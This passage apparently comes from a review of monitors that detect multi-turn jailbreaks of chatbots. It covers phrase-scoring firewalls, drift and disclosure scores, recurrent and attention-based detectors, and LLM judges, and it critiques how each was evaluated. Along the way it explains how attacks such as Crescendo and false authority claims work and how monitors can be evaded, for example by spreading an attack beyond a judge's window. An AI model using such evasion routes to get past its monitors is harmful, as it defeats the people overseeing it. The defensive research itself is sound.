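Corll designed a scoring formula for firewalls that sit between an application and a language model and have to decide within microseconds, without consulting another model. The firewall scans every message from the user or a tool for phrases in four categories: assigning the model a new role (weight 0.5), planting an instruction for later (0.4), claiming that someone has authorised the request (0.3), and probing for ways around the rules (0.3). It detects a fifth category, repetition (0.2), by comparing messages. Each message's score is the sum of the weights of the categories it matches, capped at 1.

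The formula then combines the scores for the conversation:

$$\text{score} = \min\bigl(1,\ p + \rho\, m + \delta \max(0, c-1) + \beta_e + \beta_r\bigr).$$

- $p$ is the peak, the highest score of any one message.
- $m$ is the match ratio, the share of scanned messages with a score above zero. The persistence factor $\rho$ is 0.45.
- $c$ is the number of different categories matched anywhere in the conversation. The diversity factor $\delta$ is 0.15.
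- $\beta_e$ is an escalation bonus of 0.2, which applies if the scores rise strictly over at least the last three scored turns.
- $\beta_r$ is a resampling bonus of 0.7, which applies if at least three consecutive pairs of user messages are similar. Two messages count as similar if more than half of all the different three-word sequences in them appear in both. The comparison skips messages shorter than 20 tokens (words or parts of words).

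The firewall blocks the request if the score is 0.7 or more. The resampling bonus comes from Yang and colleagues' argument that many long attacks amount to repeated attempts.

Corll works through three conversations of four user messages each. The last column adds Corll's weighted average for comparison.

| Message scores | Categories | Calculation | Score | Verdict | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
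| 0, 0, 0, 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 + 0.45 × 0.25 | 0.4125 | Allow | 0.10 |
| 0, 0.3, 0, 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 + 0.45 × 0.5 + 0.15 | 0.875 | Block | 0.23 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 + 0.45 × 1 | 0.95 | Block | 0.50 |

With a threshold of 0.7, the average misses conversations like the third. With a threshold of 0.2, it would have given the same three verdicts as the new formula, so these examples do not show that the formula is better.

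The formula accumulates little, despite its name. The match ratio is itself an average of ones and zeros, so it stops growing once every message matches. If every message assigns a role, a conversation scores 0.95 whether it has two messages or twenty.

Innocent messages also lower the ratio. If all four messages in a conversation match one category of weight 0.3, the score is 0.75 and the firewall blocks the request. If only three match, the score is 0.6375 and the request goes through. For the same reason, a single match raises the score more in a short conversation. A user who proposes a role-playing game in the second message scores 0.725 and is blocked, while the same proposal in the third message scores 0.65.

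The resampling bonus equals the blocking threshold, so it is enough to trigger a block by itself, although Corll describes it as "near-threshold". Under the published formula, the firewall would block someone who pasted in four lightly edited drafts of the same letter, even if none contained a suspicious phrase.

The kettle customer, by contrast, would pass easily. The fifth message mentions an exception on file, which might match the category for claimed authority. One match of weight 0.3 in five messages gives a score of 0.39, whether or not a manager approved the refund.

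### Testing the formula

Corll tested the formula with the firewall's single-message pattern filter switched off. The formula flagged 534 of 588 attacks (90.8% recall) and 121 of 10,066 innocent conversations (a 1.20% false-positive rate). Its precision was 81.5% and its F1 score was 85.9%.

The false-positive rate is the more trustworthy of the two main figures. The innocent conversations include 10,000 real chats from WildChat, although Corll kept only those with at least three user messages and no message marked as toxic. Corll traces the 121 false alarms to phrases that also occur in role play, fiction and ordinary discussion of AI. Some may have been real attempts to get past the model's rules, since toxicity labels are not designed to identify those.

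The attacks are much weaker evidence, because hardly any of them were originally conversations. Corll wrote nine by hand and assembled the other 579 from WildJailbreak, a collection of adversarial and harmless single prompts. Corll extracted 5,529 sentences from about 82,000 adversarial prompts, sorted them into the detector's own four phrase categories, and composed conversations from them. In 179 of these conversations, the suspicious sentences all come from one category. Another 300 mix several categories, and 100 escalate after an innocent opening.

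Corll does not explain how the sentences were sorted. If the detector's patterns did the sorting, every sentence was bound to match, and the test was largely circular, checking little more than the formula's arithmetic. The missed attacks suggest that it was not entirely circular. Corll attributes 39 of the 54 misses to conversations in a single category of weight 0.3, and calculates their score as 0.75. But the firewall blocks anything that scores 0.7 or more, so these conversations must have scored less. If the formula worked as published, at least one message in each of them failed to match. Either the sorting relied on something other than the detector's patterns, or the conversations included filler. The other 15 misses were escalating conversations whose innocent openings had lowered the match ratio.

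Even if the test is not fully circular, choosing sentences because they fit the detector's categories leaves out attacks that fit none of them. The 90.8% figure is therefore a poor guide to how many real attacks the formula would catch.

The labelling also raises the formula's measured performance. Sixty of the conversations labelled innocent contain one of the extracted attack sentences among three or four harmless messages. The formula allowed all 60, which was nearly certain because a single match of weight 0.5 in four messages scores only 0.61. If these conversations counted as attacks, recall would fall to 82.4% (534 of 648). The label is defensible for this layer because Corll's firewall has a separate filter for single messages.

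Corll also varied the persistence factor, $\rho$. Recall jumped from 77.4% at 0.375 to 89.8% at 0.400, while the false-positive rate rose only from 1.11% to 1.19%. The jump occurs because a conversation in which every message matches the same category of weight 0.3 scores $0.3 + \rho$, which reaches the threshold of 0.7 when $\rho$ is 0.4. About 73 of the attacks reached the threshold at that point. If the weight had been 0.25, they would have reached it at 0.45. Corll calls the jump a phase transition, but its position follows from the chosen weights and threshold and is not evidence of how attackers behave. A smaller rise, from 91.8% at 0.5 to 95.9% at 0.6, may have a similar cause, because conversations in which three in four messages match reach the threshold at about 0.53.

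Corll chose 0.45 as the value with the highest F1, but the published rates give a slightly higher F1 at 0.6 (86.5%), with about 30 more false alarms. Corll picked the setting using the same conversations that produced the headline results, so those results may be a little better than they would be on new data.

Recall was zero on the innocuously worded Crescendo-style conversations mentioned earlier and on social-engineering attempts from an Anthropic dataset. Corll considers these attacks out of scope and leaves them out of the 90.8% recall figure. That is fair for a phrase-matching firewall, but these are the attacks a message filter most needs help with. Parapet's *Open-source LLM security*, the website for Corll's firewall, advertises the recall and false-positive rate without mentioning that the attacks were synthetic.

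*The Mirror Design Pattern* (Corll, 2026), a later paper on another layer of the same firewall, is more careful about data. It reports that early results for a trained single-message filter were too high because examples had leaked between the training and test sets, with 18.6% contamination in one baseline. The peak-plus-accumulation formula is not trained, so it cannot have memorised examples this way. But the paper also reports that the trained filter still fails to distinguish quoting or discussing an attack from carrying one out, and pattern matching has the same problem. A security lecturer's questions could match attack patterns in every message, and the persistence term would then count one repeated mistake as additional evidence.

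### Accumulating disclosures

When the user's wording shows no sign of manipulation, a monitor can track what the model has revealed. Mishra and colleagues build a profile of each person, organisation or place from the details that the model's replies disclose, and weight each detail by its sensitivity. The risk score grows faster as a profile nears completion. If all the details are equally sensitive, half a profile scores 0.125 and a complete one scores 1. Innocent messages do not lower the score, because the user still has the information. For very long sessions, Mishra and colleagues suggest gradually reducing the weight of old details so that the score reflects recent disclosures.

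The method depends on recognising which details matter. In Mishra and colleagues' test data, harmless conversations about historical figures such as Marie Curie could get higher risk scores than attempts to profile fictional people, because the software recognised more names in the harmless conversations.

Mishra and colleagues combine the disclosure score with scores for topic drift and for a decline in the model's refusals. They use a weighted average, so the combined score again cannot exceed its highest component. With the default weights, if the refusal score is at its maximum and the other two are zero, the session scores 0.20, which is below the default warning level of 0.45.

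Mishra and colleagues tested this average on synthetic sessions of eight exchanges, in which every attack had an innocent counterpart on the same topic. The AUC was about 0.60 on the first version of the test and 0.52, barely better than chance, on a later version with reworded messages and five kinds of attack. Searching for better weights raised the second figure to 0.78, but the best combination put 95% of the weight on the refusal signal and none on topic drift. They keep the average to see which signals contributed to an alert, and use a trained model to detect attacks.

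## Trained detectors that follow a conversation

A running score reduces each message to one number and combines these numbers by a preset rule. A trained detector keeps more information about each turn and learns from labelled conversations which sequences are suspicious. Most trained detectors first convert text into an embedding, a list of numbers (a vector) that represents its meaning, so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors.

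### Measuring topic drift

The usual way to compare two embeddings $a$ and $b$ is the cosine distance,

$$d(a,b) = 1 - \frac{a \cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|},$$

which is 0 if the vectors point in the same direction, 1 if they are at right angles and 2 if they are opposite. For example, the distance between (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) is 0.4. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of entries, but the calculation is the same.

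A monitor can use this distance to measure topic drift in several ways. *Time-To-Inconsistency* (2025), a study of how long language models withstand adversarial conversations, compares each user message with the previous one and with the whole conversation so far, and also tracks the total distance travelled. Mishra and colleagues compare a summary of the current conversation with the purpose the user gave at the start. The choice of comparison matters because small steps can add up. If each turn is 0.10 from the one before and every step goes in the same direction, the fourth turn is 0.78 from the first.

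Drift alone is weak evidence of intent, since innocent conversations also change subject and manipulative ones may not. The kettle customer talks about returning a kettle throughout, so the conversation hardly drifts. *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), which analyses spoken conversations between people and a language model, found that in every experimental condition the people moved further from the starting point than the model did. In one condition the conversation drifted continuously, and the model's later replies moved towards the user. A drift monitor might have flagged that pattern, although nobody was attacking the model.

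Mishra and colleagues' synthetic sessions match attacks and innocent conversations for topic and length. On these sessions, a detector that used only the largest drift in each session had an AUC of 0.55, barely better than chance. With its threshold set to catch 90% of attacks, it flagged two-thirds of the innocent sessions.

The overall figure combines very different results for different kinds of attack. Drift separated attacks from innocent sessions almost perfectly when the user split up a harmful request (AUC 0.99) or wore down the model's refusals (1.00). For attacks that gathered details about a person, the AUC was zero, meaning every innocent session drifted more than every attack. Results this extreme probably come from the templates that Mishra and colleagues used to generate the sessions. Still, a monitor would need information about the kind of attack in advance to determine whether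 high drift indicated an attack or an innocent session.

A monitor could instead measure what each message resembles, ignoring how far the conversation has moved. *vLLM Semantic Router* (2026) describes software that routes requests to different models and monitors them this way. The software compares each message with stored examples of jailbreaks and benign messages, and calculates how much closer it is to the jailbreaks. It then uses the highest score in the conversation, so a suspicious message still counts after the user changes the subject. But if no message resembles the stored jailbreaks, the highest score stays low.

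A detector that flags conversations for being close to dangerous subjects also penalises people who discuss those subjects for good reasons. Yan and colleagues tried to prevent their SafeDream detector from relying on subject matter by adding innocent conversations on the same topics as the attacks to its training data. The detector then had to use some other difference, such as how the conversation developed.

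### The shape of the path

*PsychoPass*, a working paper from the Indian Institute of Management Bangalore, treats the embeddings of successive messages as points along a path and tests whether the path's shape gives early warning of a successful attack. One feature is the path's total length $L$. Another is $D/L$, where $D$ is the straight-line distance from the first message to the last. This ratio is near 1 if the path is almost straight and near 0 if it wanders or comes back towards its start. Other features describe timing, such as the longest run of messages in which one entry of the embedding never rises.

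The data came from 7,525 automated Crescendo attacks on four models, and 69.6% of the attacks succeeded. Two simple classifiers trained to distinguish successful attacks from failed ones reached an AUC of 0.99.

Almost all of this came from the length of the conversations. The attack software stopped as soon as it succeeded, after 3.3 exchanges on average, but failed attacks continued to the limit of eight. Counting exchanges was therefore enough to predict most outcomes. Removing the count from the features made no difference, because the path gets longer with every message and so its length also reflects the number of exchanges.

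To remove this advantage, *PsychoPass* kept only the first six exchanges of conversations that had at least six. The AUC fell to between 0.65 and 0.70. It was similar whether the embeddings came from word counts or from a large neural network, so such a monitor would need little compute. With only the first two exchanges, the AUC was 0.61. Llama Guard 4, a guard model from Meta, scored 0.57 on all six exchanges and 0.49 on the first four.

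So the shape of the path carries a little information early on. About 30% of the attacks that the classifiers predicted would succeed did so, compared with 22% of all the attacks in this reduced set. The set also left out most of the successful attacks, because they ended before the sixth exchange. It kept only the slowest, about 640 of some 5,200.

For a monitor, the main limitation is that the data contains no innocent conversations. *PsychoPass* predicts which attacks will succeed, but a shop needs to know which customers are attacking. A feature that helps predict an attack's success could be useless for telling attackers from ordinary customers.

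Differences in length can distort tests of manipulation detectors too. Mishra and colleagues found that in their version of CoSafe, a collection of multi-turn attacks, every attack had three user messages and every comparison conversation had one, so a program that only counted messages would get a perfect score.

### DeepContext

*DeepContext* describes a detector from the security company Highflame that learns from the sequence of embeddings without reducing it to a few geometric features. It processes a conversation one turn at a time.

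An encoder based on BERT, a small language model for analysing text, first converts the newest message into an embedding $e_t$ of 1,024 numbers. The encoder has learned to give more weight to words that matter for safety, such as those typical of attempts to override a model's instructions, whereas general-purpose embeddings mostly reflect subject matter.

The detector then updates its conversation state, a vector $h_t$ of 2,048 numbers, with a gated recurrent unit (GRU), a standard neural-network component for handling sequences:

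$$\begin{aligned}
z_t &= \sigma(W_z e_t + U_z h_{t-1} + b_z) \\
r_t &= \sigma(W_r e_t + U_r h_{t-1} + b_r) \\
\tilde{h}_t &= \tanh(W e_t + U(r_t \odot h_{t-1}) + b) \\
h_t &= (1 - z_t) \odot h_{t-1} + z_t \odot \tilde{h}_t
\end{aligned}$$

Training determines the matrices $W$ and $U$ and the vectors $b$. The function $\sigma$ maps each number to the range from 0 to 1, and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The third line computes a proposed state $\tilde{h}_t$ from the newest message and the old state, and the reset gate $r_t$ controls how much the old state contributes. The update gate $z_t$ then sets how far to move from the old state to the proposed one.

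Suppose one entry of the state is 0.80 after a suspicious message, and the candidate value for that entry is 0.10 at each innocent message that follows. If the update gate is 0.2, the entry falls to $0.8 \times 0.80 + 0.2 \times 0.10 = 0.66$ after one innocent message and to 0.33 after five. If the gate is 0.02, the entry is still 0.73 after five. The gate depends on the message and the current state, so the detector can learn to preserve a warning sign through small talk. The averages discussed earlier cannot do this, because every innocent message dilutes them.

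A state that changes slowly might also blunt the effect of a single blatant message. To avoid this, DeepContext has a shortcut that passes the newest embedding directly to the final classifier, alongside an enlarged version of the state:

$$R_t = [\phi(h_t);\ e_t].$$

The semicolon means that the two vectors are joined end to end. The classifier converts $R_t$ into a probability that the conversation is harmful.

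One published example comes from a public exercise in attacking chatbots. The model tells the user that only representatives of certain organisations may change its data, and the user asks who it thinks the user is. DeepContext then raises its risk score to 0.54 and blocks the conversation. The question is harmless by itself, and the user doesn't claim to be an administrator until the next message. The block was correct here, but a curious user could ask the same question at the same point.

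Highflame trained the detector on 437,058 conversations, about 20% of them malicious. To focus training on difficult cases, it multiplied each example's loss (the penalty for an inaccurate prediction) by $(1-p)^2$, where $p$ is the probability the detector gives to the correct answer. The multiplier is 0.01 when $p$ is 0.9 and 0.25 when $p$ is 0.5.

### How DeepContext performed

The test set contained 210 multi-turn attacks from six sources and 800 innocent conversations from four. DeepContext had a recall of 83%, a precision of 86% and an F1 of 0.84. These figures imply that it caught about 174 attacks and raised about 28 false alarms, a false-positive rate of roughly 3.5%. On average, it flagged an attack at about the fourth turn.

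| Detector | Recall | Precision | F1 | Time per turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepContext | 83% | 86% | 0.84 | 19 ms |
| Llama Prompt Guard 2 | 60% | 76% | 0.67 | 4 ms |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 | 57% | 83% | 0.67 | 125 ms |
| GPT-5 nano | 55% | 81% | 0.65 | 317 ms |
| DeBERTa prompt-injection classifier | 61% | 62% | 0.62 | 4 ms |
| Google Cloud Model Armor | 54% | 63% | 0.58 | 81 ms |
| Qwen3Guard | 36% | 84% | 0.51 | 64 ms |
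| Llama Guard 4 | 42% | 65% | 0.51 | 43 ms |
| AWS prompt-attack guardrail | 40% | 36% | 0.38 | 235 ms |
| Azure Prompt Shield | 11% | 62% | 0.19 | 77 ms |

The times for the cloud services and GPT-5 nano include sending the text over a network. DeepContext took 19 milliseconds on both an A100 graphics processor and a much smaller T4, and 474 milliseconds on an ordinary processor. Its time per turn should stay about the same as the conversation gets longer, because it processes only the newest message and a fixed-size state.

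The lead in F1 is large, but the test favours DeepContext in two ways. First, the attacks have a median of seven turns and the innocent conversations only four. A recurrent network can easily learn to count turns, so some of the accuracy may come from length, as most of it did in *PsychoPass*. Second, three of the ten test sources, which supplied 70 of the attacks and 200 of the innocent conversations, also supplied other conversations for training. Most of the competing detectors were not trained on these sources. Highflame also found some false alarms in complex conversations about calling software functions, where DeepContext seems to have mistaken technical instructions for malicious code.

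*DeepContext* also reports no results for a version without the recurrent state, so the test does not show how much following the conversation helped. The evidence for the shortcut is slightly better. On JailbreakBench, which consists of single messages, the detector caught every attack with a precision of 95%. This shows that the detector can work without history, but a version without the shortcut might have done as well.

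Mishra and colleagues make the missing comparison for a smaller GRU. Their detector, CRA-Net, receives eight numbers per exchange, including measures of drift, disclosure and refusal. On their synthetic test it had an AUC of 0.99, compared with 0.79 for a network that received only the highest value of each number over the session and so could not use the order of the exchanges. With thresholds set to catch 90% of attacks, CRA-Net had a false-positive rate of 0.8%, compared with 61% for the other network.

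This is good evidence that order matters on that test, but the result is fragile. CRA-Net's training includes a penalty that discourages it from relying on session length. Without the penalty, the AUC fell to 0.88 and the false-positive rate rose to 45%, even though every session had eight exchanges and length could not have helped to classify them.

CRA-Net also had an AUC of 0.92 on attacks written by people, after training only on synthetic sessions. All of these conversations had three user messages, so the detector could not have identified attacks by counting messages. But the 750 attacks came from CoSafe and the 222 innocent conversations came from ShareGPT, a collection of chats that users chose to share, so the score may partly reflect other differences between the two collections.

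### A detector that can look back

A recurrent detector has to select which details to keep before later turns show which ones matter. If it discards a detail from the second turn, it cannot recover it when the eighth turn makes it important. The detector that Hu and colleagues built at Zscaler keeps the earlier turns available and works on two levels.

The lower level is an encoder with 278 million parameters that processes each turn separately. It adds a marker for whether the user or the model wrote the turn, and produces a vector of 768 numbers summarising the whole turn and a vector for each token.

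The upper level combines the turns using attention, the main operation in modern language models. Attention updates a vector by adding a weighted mixture of other vectors, with the largest weights on those the network has learned to treat as most relevant. The upper level first applies self-attention to the summaries, so that each summary draws information from all the others. The network can then detect, for instance, that the user has returned to a request the model refused three turns earlier. An additional vector collects evidence about the conversation as a whole.

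Summaries lose detail, so each upper layer also applies cross-attention, in which the summaries draw on the token vectors from every turn. For example, a summary might include only the fact that the kettle customer mentioned an approval, but cross-attention gives the detector access to the exact wording of both the customer's message and the bot's own note.

After four such layers, the detector calculates the probability that the conversation is a jailbreak. It uses only the conversation up to the user's latest message, without the model's final reply.

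The detector reads at most the first 256 tokens of each turn and only the most recent 24 turns, so it does not read a false claim at the end of a long message or one from 30 turns ago.

### The cost of reading everything together

A simpler design would join all the turns into one text and compare every token with every other. With 24 turns of 256 tokens, the text has 6,144 tokens, and each layer compares

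$$6{,}144^2 \approx 37.7 \text{ million}$$

pairs. Encoding the turns separately requires only

$$24 \times 256^2 \approx 1.57 \text{ million},$$

which is 24 times fewer. The upper level adds little to this. It has 25 vectors (24 summaries and the one for the whole conversation), so each layer needs $25^2 = 625$ comparisons for self-attention and $25 \times 6{,}144 = 153{,}600$ for cross-attention. The lower level has 12 layers and the upper level four, giving about 19.5 million comparisons altogether. A 12-layer encoder that read the joined text would make 453 million.

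Counting pairs exaggerates the saving, because an encoder also does a fixed amount of work on each token in either design. For a standard encoder of this size, that work is about 7.1 million multiplications per token in each layer. Attention adds about 9.4 million if the encoder reads the joined text and 0.4 million if it reads the turns separately. Reading the turns separately therefore cuts the total calculation by roughly half, not by a factor of 24. A live service could save much more by storing the encodings of earlier turns and encoding only the newest one.

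### How the hierarchical detector performed

On the test of 14,038 conversations described earlier, Hu and colleagues compared their detector with several general-purpose language models:

| Detector | Recall | Precision | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical detector | 92.1% | 95.9% | 2.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 78.3% | 90.6% | 5.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 66.1% | 91.7% | 4.3% |
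| Claude Sonnet 4 | 59.1% | 91.7% | 3.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, last four turns only | 36.2% | 88.5% | 3.4% |

Claude Opus 4.7 was the strongest competitor. It missed about 1,270 attacks, compared with 465 for the hierarchical detector, and raised about twice as many false alarms. Its recall of 78.3% and precision of 90.6% give an F1 of 0.840, which is 0.10 below the hierarchical detector's. Hu and colleagues report an F1 of 0.869 and therefore a gap of only 0.07, but their figure matches the average of the F1 scores for detecting attacks and for detecting innocent conversations, not the F1 for attacks alone.

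To find out which parts of the design mattered, Hu and colleagues removed them in turn:

| Version | Recall | False-positive rate | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full detector | 92.1% | 2.8% | 0.987 |
| Self-attention only | 90.8% | 5.1% | 0.980 |
| Cross-attention only | 78.3% | 3.0% | 0.967 |
| Average of the turn summaries | 75.6% | 4.6% | 0.960 |

Most of the improvement in recall came from relating the turns to one another. The full detector caught about 970 more attacks than the version that only averaged the summaries. Using the individual words mainly reduced false alarms, from about 416 to 231. All the versions used a threshold of 0.5. Some of these differences might shrink if each version had its own threshold, since the AUCs are closer together than the recall figures.

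The averaging version ignores the order of the turns, yet its recall is close to that of Claude Opus 4.7 and it raises fewer false alarms. Training on similar conversations therefore seems to explain much of the detector's lead over Claude, separately from its ability to follow how a conversation develops.

Hu and colleagues also varied the number of upper layers from one to five. A single layer achieved a recall of 90.3% and a false-positive rate of 3.0%, so more layers helped only slightly. Four layers did best, but this comparison used the same test set as the main results, which may make those results a little too favourable.

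They suggest that the detector has learned to recognise escalation, because it attends more to late turns in jailbreaks than in innocent conversations. At turn 21, cross-attention was 16 times stronger in the jailbreaks. This is weak evidence of escalation, because they do not report matching the two groups for length, and a short conversation has no turn 21 to attend to.

### Whose conversations, and whose tests

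Of the 8,182 innocent conversations in Hu and colleagues' test, 6,665 (81%) come from four collections that also supplied innocent conversations for training: UltraChat, WildChat, ShareGPT and OpenAssistant. Hu and colleagues removed duplicates, even excluding test conversations whose first or last user message also appeared in the training data. The detector had therefore not memorised the answers, but it was trained on many conversations of the same kind. This overlap is hard to reconcile with their description of the test as "out-of-distribution", meaning unlike the training data.

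Software generated about 3,200 of the 5,856 attacks in the test, using strategies that also appear in the training data. These attacks may share patterns of phrasing that real attackers don't use. Some of the innocent conversations are also synthetic, though, so the detector could not succeed just by flagging machine-written text.

Another 1,250 or so of the innocent conversations are hard negatives, generated to resemble attacks or to discuss security. Hu and colleagues do not report a separate false-positive rate for these. If all 231 false alarms fell among them, the rate would be about 18.5%, which would matter to a business whose customers often have conversations like these.

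Both DeepContext and the hierarchical detector come from security vendors that tested their own systems. Zscaler (2026) markets AI guardrail detectors, and *Highflame Platform*, an entry in CybersecTools' directory of security products, lists guardrails that adapt over a multi-turn conversation as one of Highflame's features. The vendors chose the test data, the competing systems and those systems' settings. For example, Zscaler gave one of the three Llama-based competitors only the last four turns. The other two, however, received the whole conversation and still caught only 37% and 47% of the attacks.

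*SpecGuard* (2026), which also presents a new detector, reports a similar advantage for systems that follow the conversation. On SafeDialBench, a collection of multi-turn attacks, SpecGuard caught 97.6% and SafeDream 91.8%, both with false-positive rates just under 7%. Two guardrail classifiers caught 61% and 68%, with higher false-positive rates. The evidence for this advantage therefore does not come only from the two vendors, but none of these figures shows how well a detector would work for a business whose customers' conversations are new to it.

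### When the innocent conversations change

In the study of GradSafe discussed earlier, Sheta and colleagues also measured how much the choice of innocent conversations can matter. Their detector pairs the user's text $x$ with a short phrase of agreement $t$ and calculates the gradient, the direction in which training would adjust the model's parameters to make that phrase more likely. The score is the cosine similarity between this gradient and a reference direction $g$ obtained from known unsafe requests:

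$$S(x) = \cos\bigl(\nabla_\theta\, \mathcal{L}(x \oplus t,\ t),\ g\bigr).$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the training loss, $\oplus$ joins the two texts, and $\theta$ is the small set of parameters that unsafe requests affect most clearly. This detector keeps the highest score from any window of user messages, instead of learning how to combine turns as DeepContext and the hierarchical detector do.

Sheta and colleagues first compared the 537 human-written attacks with 183 innocent conversations that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had generated on subjects such as cooking and travel. With windows of three messages, the AUC was 0.98. When they replaced the synthetic conversations with the 2,000 real ones from WildChat, the AUC fell to 0.76.

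The effect on false alarms was far worse. The threshold that worked best on the synthetic conversations flagged 8.7% of them but 90.85% of the real ones, or about 1,817 of the 2,000. A company that had tested only on synthetic conversations would have wrongly concluded that the monitor was usable.

Conversation length cannot be the main explanation for the rise in false positives. The synthetic conversations were mostly two turns long, and longer conversations contain more windows that might produce a high score. But even when the detector gave each conversation a single score for all of the user's messages, the false-positive rate rose from 15% to 91%. Some of the WildChat conversations contain jailbreak templates or role play that looks like an attack, so a few of the false alarms may have been correct, but the proportion of ordinary users who attack a chatbot is far below 90%.

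A different threshold would reduce the false alarms, but the detector would then miss many attacks. The best setting, windows of a single message, gave an AUC of 0.81. At a threshold that flagged 10% of innocent conversations, the detector caught 51% of the attacks. Sheta and colleagues tried three ways of improving the three-message version, including subtracting the effect of the surrounding conversation, but all of them made it worse.

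The results also depended on the model. Those figures are for Llama 3.1 8B. On Qwen2.5-7B, with a reference direction calculated for that model, the AUC was between 0.55 and 0.59 for every window size. Scoring the whole history together worked best on Qwen, the reverse of the result on Llama. Qiu and Li's detector also did better with the accumulated history. Sheta and colleagues' explanation that longer windows dilute the signal therefore fits the Llama results but does not establish a general rule. They recommend choosing the window separately for each model and setting the threshold on real conversations from the service where the detector will run.

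## Language models and written rules that review the whole conversation

A trained detector needs thousands of labelled conversations, and it returns a probability without giving a reason. A more direct approach is to give a language model the transcript and ask whether the user is manipulating the assistant. The operator can write the rules in ordinary English, change them without retraining, and ask for an explanation. In the refund example, the operator could include the shop's returns policy in the prompt and ask whether a manager ever approved the exception. DeepContext and the hierarchical detector cannot take such a policy into account.

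Even a strong model may do worse than a trained detector, as Claude Opus 4.7 did in the test by Hu and colleagues. *SafeTy Reasoning Elicitation Alignment for Multi-Turn Dialogues* (Kuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested each of five off-the-shelf models as a monitor between an attacker and GPT-4.1. The monitor read the dialogue and added a warning to the user's message if it detected a risk. GPT-4.1 then decided whether to answer. Three multi-turn attack methods succeeded on average 83% of the time without a monitor and 66% to 79% of the time with one, depending on the model used.

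The weakest of the five included a DeepSeek model with only 1.5 billion parameters. Kuo and colleagues trained it further on 2,177 dialogues, with labels from people and written reasoning from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the attacks' average success fell to 41%. Training therefore mattered more than the ability to read a transcript. Success fell from 88% to 18% for Crescendo, but only from 100% to 90% for X-Teaming, an automated method in which several AI agents plan and revise the attack. GPT-4.1's score on MMLU, a general-knowledge exam, fell from 91.3% to 87.2%, perhaps because the monitor attached warnings to ordinary exam questions.

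### The whole transcript or the last few turns

Giving the judge more of the conversation should help, and *DeepContext* reports a test of this on its 1,010 conversations. Four language models judged each conversation twice, once in full and once using only the last five turns (a sliding window).

| Model | F1, full conversation | F1, last five turns |
|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3.3 | 0.65 | 0.67 |
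| GPT-5 nano | 0.58 | 0.65 |
| Qwen3Guard | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 0.42 | 0.51 |

None of the models did better with the full conversation. Highflame's explanation is that a long innocent opening dilutes the signal from the few suspicious messages. The earlier comparison with DeepContext used the five-turn scores, which were from the better setting for these models.

Until the sixth turn of a conversation, a model receives the same text in both settings. At least half of the innocent conversations ended before then, but most of the attacks did not. The lower scores therefore probably reflect missed attacks more than extra false alarms. This fits the dilution explanation, although F1 alone cannot confirm it. The difference for Granite Guardian is too small to mean much with only 210 attacks. All four models are fairly small, and larger ones may perform better on long transcripts.

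A window also saves money. A monitor that rereads the transcript after every exchange processes the first message again each time. If each exchange adds 300 tokens, checking a conversation of 20 exchanges this way means reading

$$300 \times (1 + 2 + \dots + 20) = 63{,}000$$

tokens. A window of five exchanges reduces this to 27,000, and reading each exchange only once takes 6,000. Providers can store the processed form of earlier text, which avoids some of the repeated work.

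A user can evade a monitor that reads only a window of recent turns by spreading an attack over more turns than the window covers. The window can also leave out relevant facts. In the refund example, a monitor that reads only the last five turns cannot check whether a manager approved the refund earlier.

Attacks can outlast a short window. In *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, Salmani and Lewis (2026) had one copy of a model press another for harmful help over 51 replies. They tested three open models on two harmful requests. Depending on the model and request, Llama Guard 4 judged 85–100% of first replies safe, but only 38–61% of sixth replies and 15–44% of last replies. Later in the conversations, the attacker's messages generally became more innocuous while the replies kept getting worse. A monitor that checked only recent user messages might therefore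 have rated the risk as falling.

Those percentages depend on a single judge, Llama Guard 4, whose F1 fell the most on full transcripts in the DeepContext test. If it also read the earlier messages, a hostile history could have made it flag harmless replies, or the extra text could have diluted harmful replies and made it miss them. Salmani and Lewis left checks by other classifiers or human reviewers for later work.

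A monitor can compress a conversation instead of cutting off old turns. Kim (2026), in *Defensive M2S*, trained guard models on conversations condensed into a single short text. The best version caught 93.8% of attacks on SafeDialBench and processed 173 tokens per conversation instead of 3,231. This recall figure does not measure how many innocent conversations the monitor would flag. Removing 95% of the text also presumably removes most of what the assistant wrote, and the false approval in the refund example was in the assistant's own note.

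### THRD's risk score

*THRD* describes a defence that divides the judgement into three smaller ones and combines the answers with a formula. Each judgement comes from a prompt to a language model:

- The turn-level risk assessor rates the user's newest message from 1 to 5.
- The historical context analyser reads the conversation in order and labels it safe or unsafe. It looks for role-play set-ups, increasingly sensitive topics and earlier requests that together form most of an attack.
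- The response evaluator decides whether the assistant's reply might help someone cause harm later, even if the reply breaks no rule. It runs only in certain cases, such as when the newest message has a medium risk rating.

The score for exchange $i$ is

$$F^{(i)} = R_i + \Lambda(R_i)\sqrt{\alpha \hat{J}_h^2 + \beta \hat{J}_r^2}, \qquad \Lambda(R_i) = 1 - \frac{R_i - 1}{4}.$$

Here $R_i$ is the rating of the newest message. The terms $\hat{J}_h$ and $\hat{J}_r$ are the verdicts on the history and the reply from the previous exchange. Each equals a constant $\gamma$ if the verdict was bad and 0 otherwise. The weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set their relative importance. The factor $\Lambda$ gives the history full weight when the newest message looks harmless and no weight when its rating is 5.

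The assistant replies normally if the score is at most 2, replies under extra safety instructions if it is above 2 and at most 3.5, and refuses if it is higher. A message rated 4 or 5 therefore always leads to a refusal, and the history affects the outcome only for messages rated 1 to 3. Suppose that $\gamma = 2$ and $\alpha = \beta = 0.5$. If both earlier verdicts were bad, the square root equals 2, so a message rated 3 scores $3 + 0.5 \times 2 = 4$ and the assistant refuses. After a clean history, the same message scores 3 and gets a reply under the extra safety instructions.

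Two further rules make THRD stricter. Once the assistant has refused, it refuses everything else in that conversation. THRD also adds a penalty when risk rises over three exchanges, but constant scores also satisfy the published condition, $F^{(i-2)} \le F^{(i-1)} \le F^{(i)}$. If every message scored exactly 2, any positive penalty would move the third message into the cautious range.

The tests used X-Teaming and Tempest, an automated attack that explores several branches of a conversation. The ranges below cover two collections of harmful requests.

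| Model under attack | Attack | Success without defence | Success with THRD |
|---|---|---|---|
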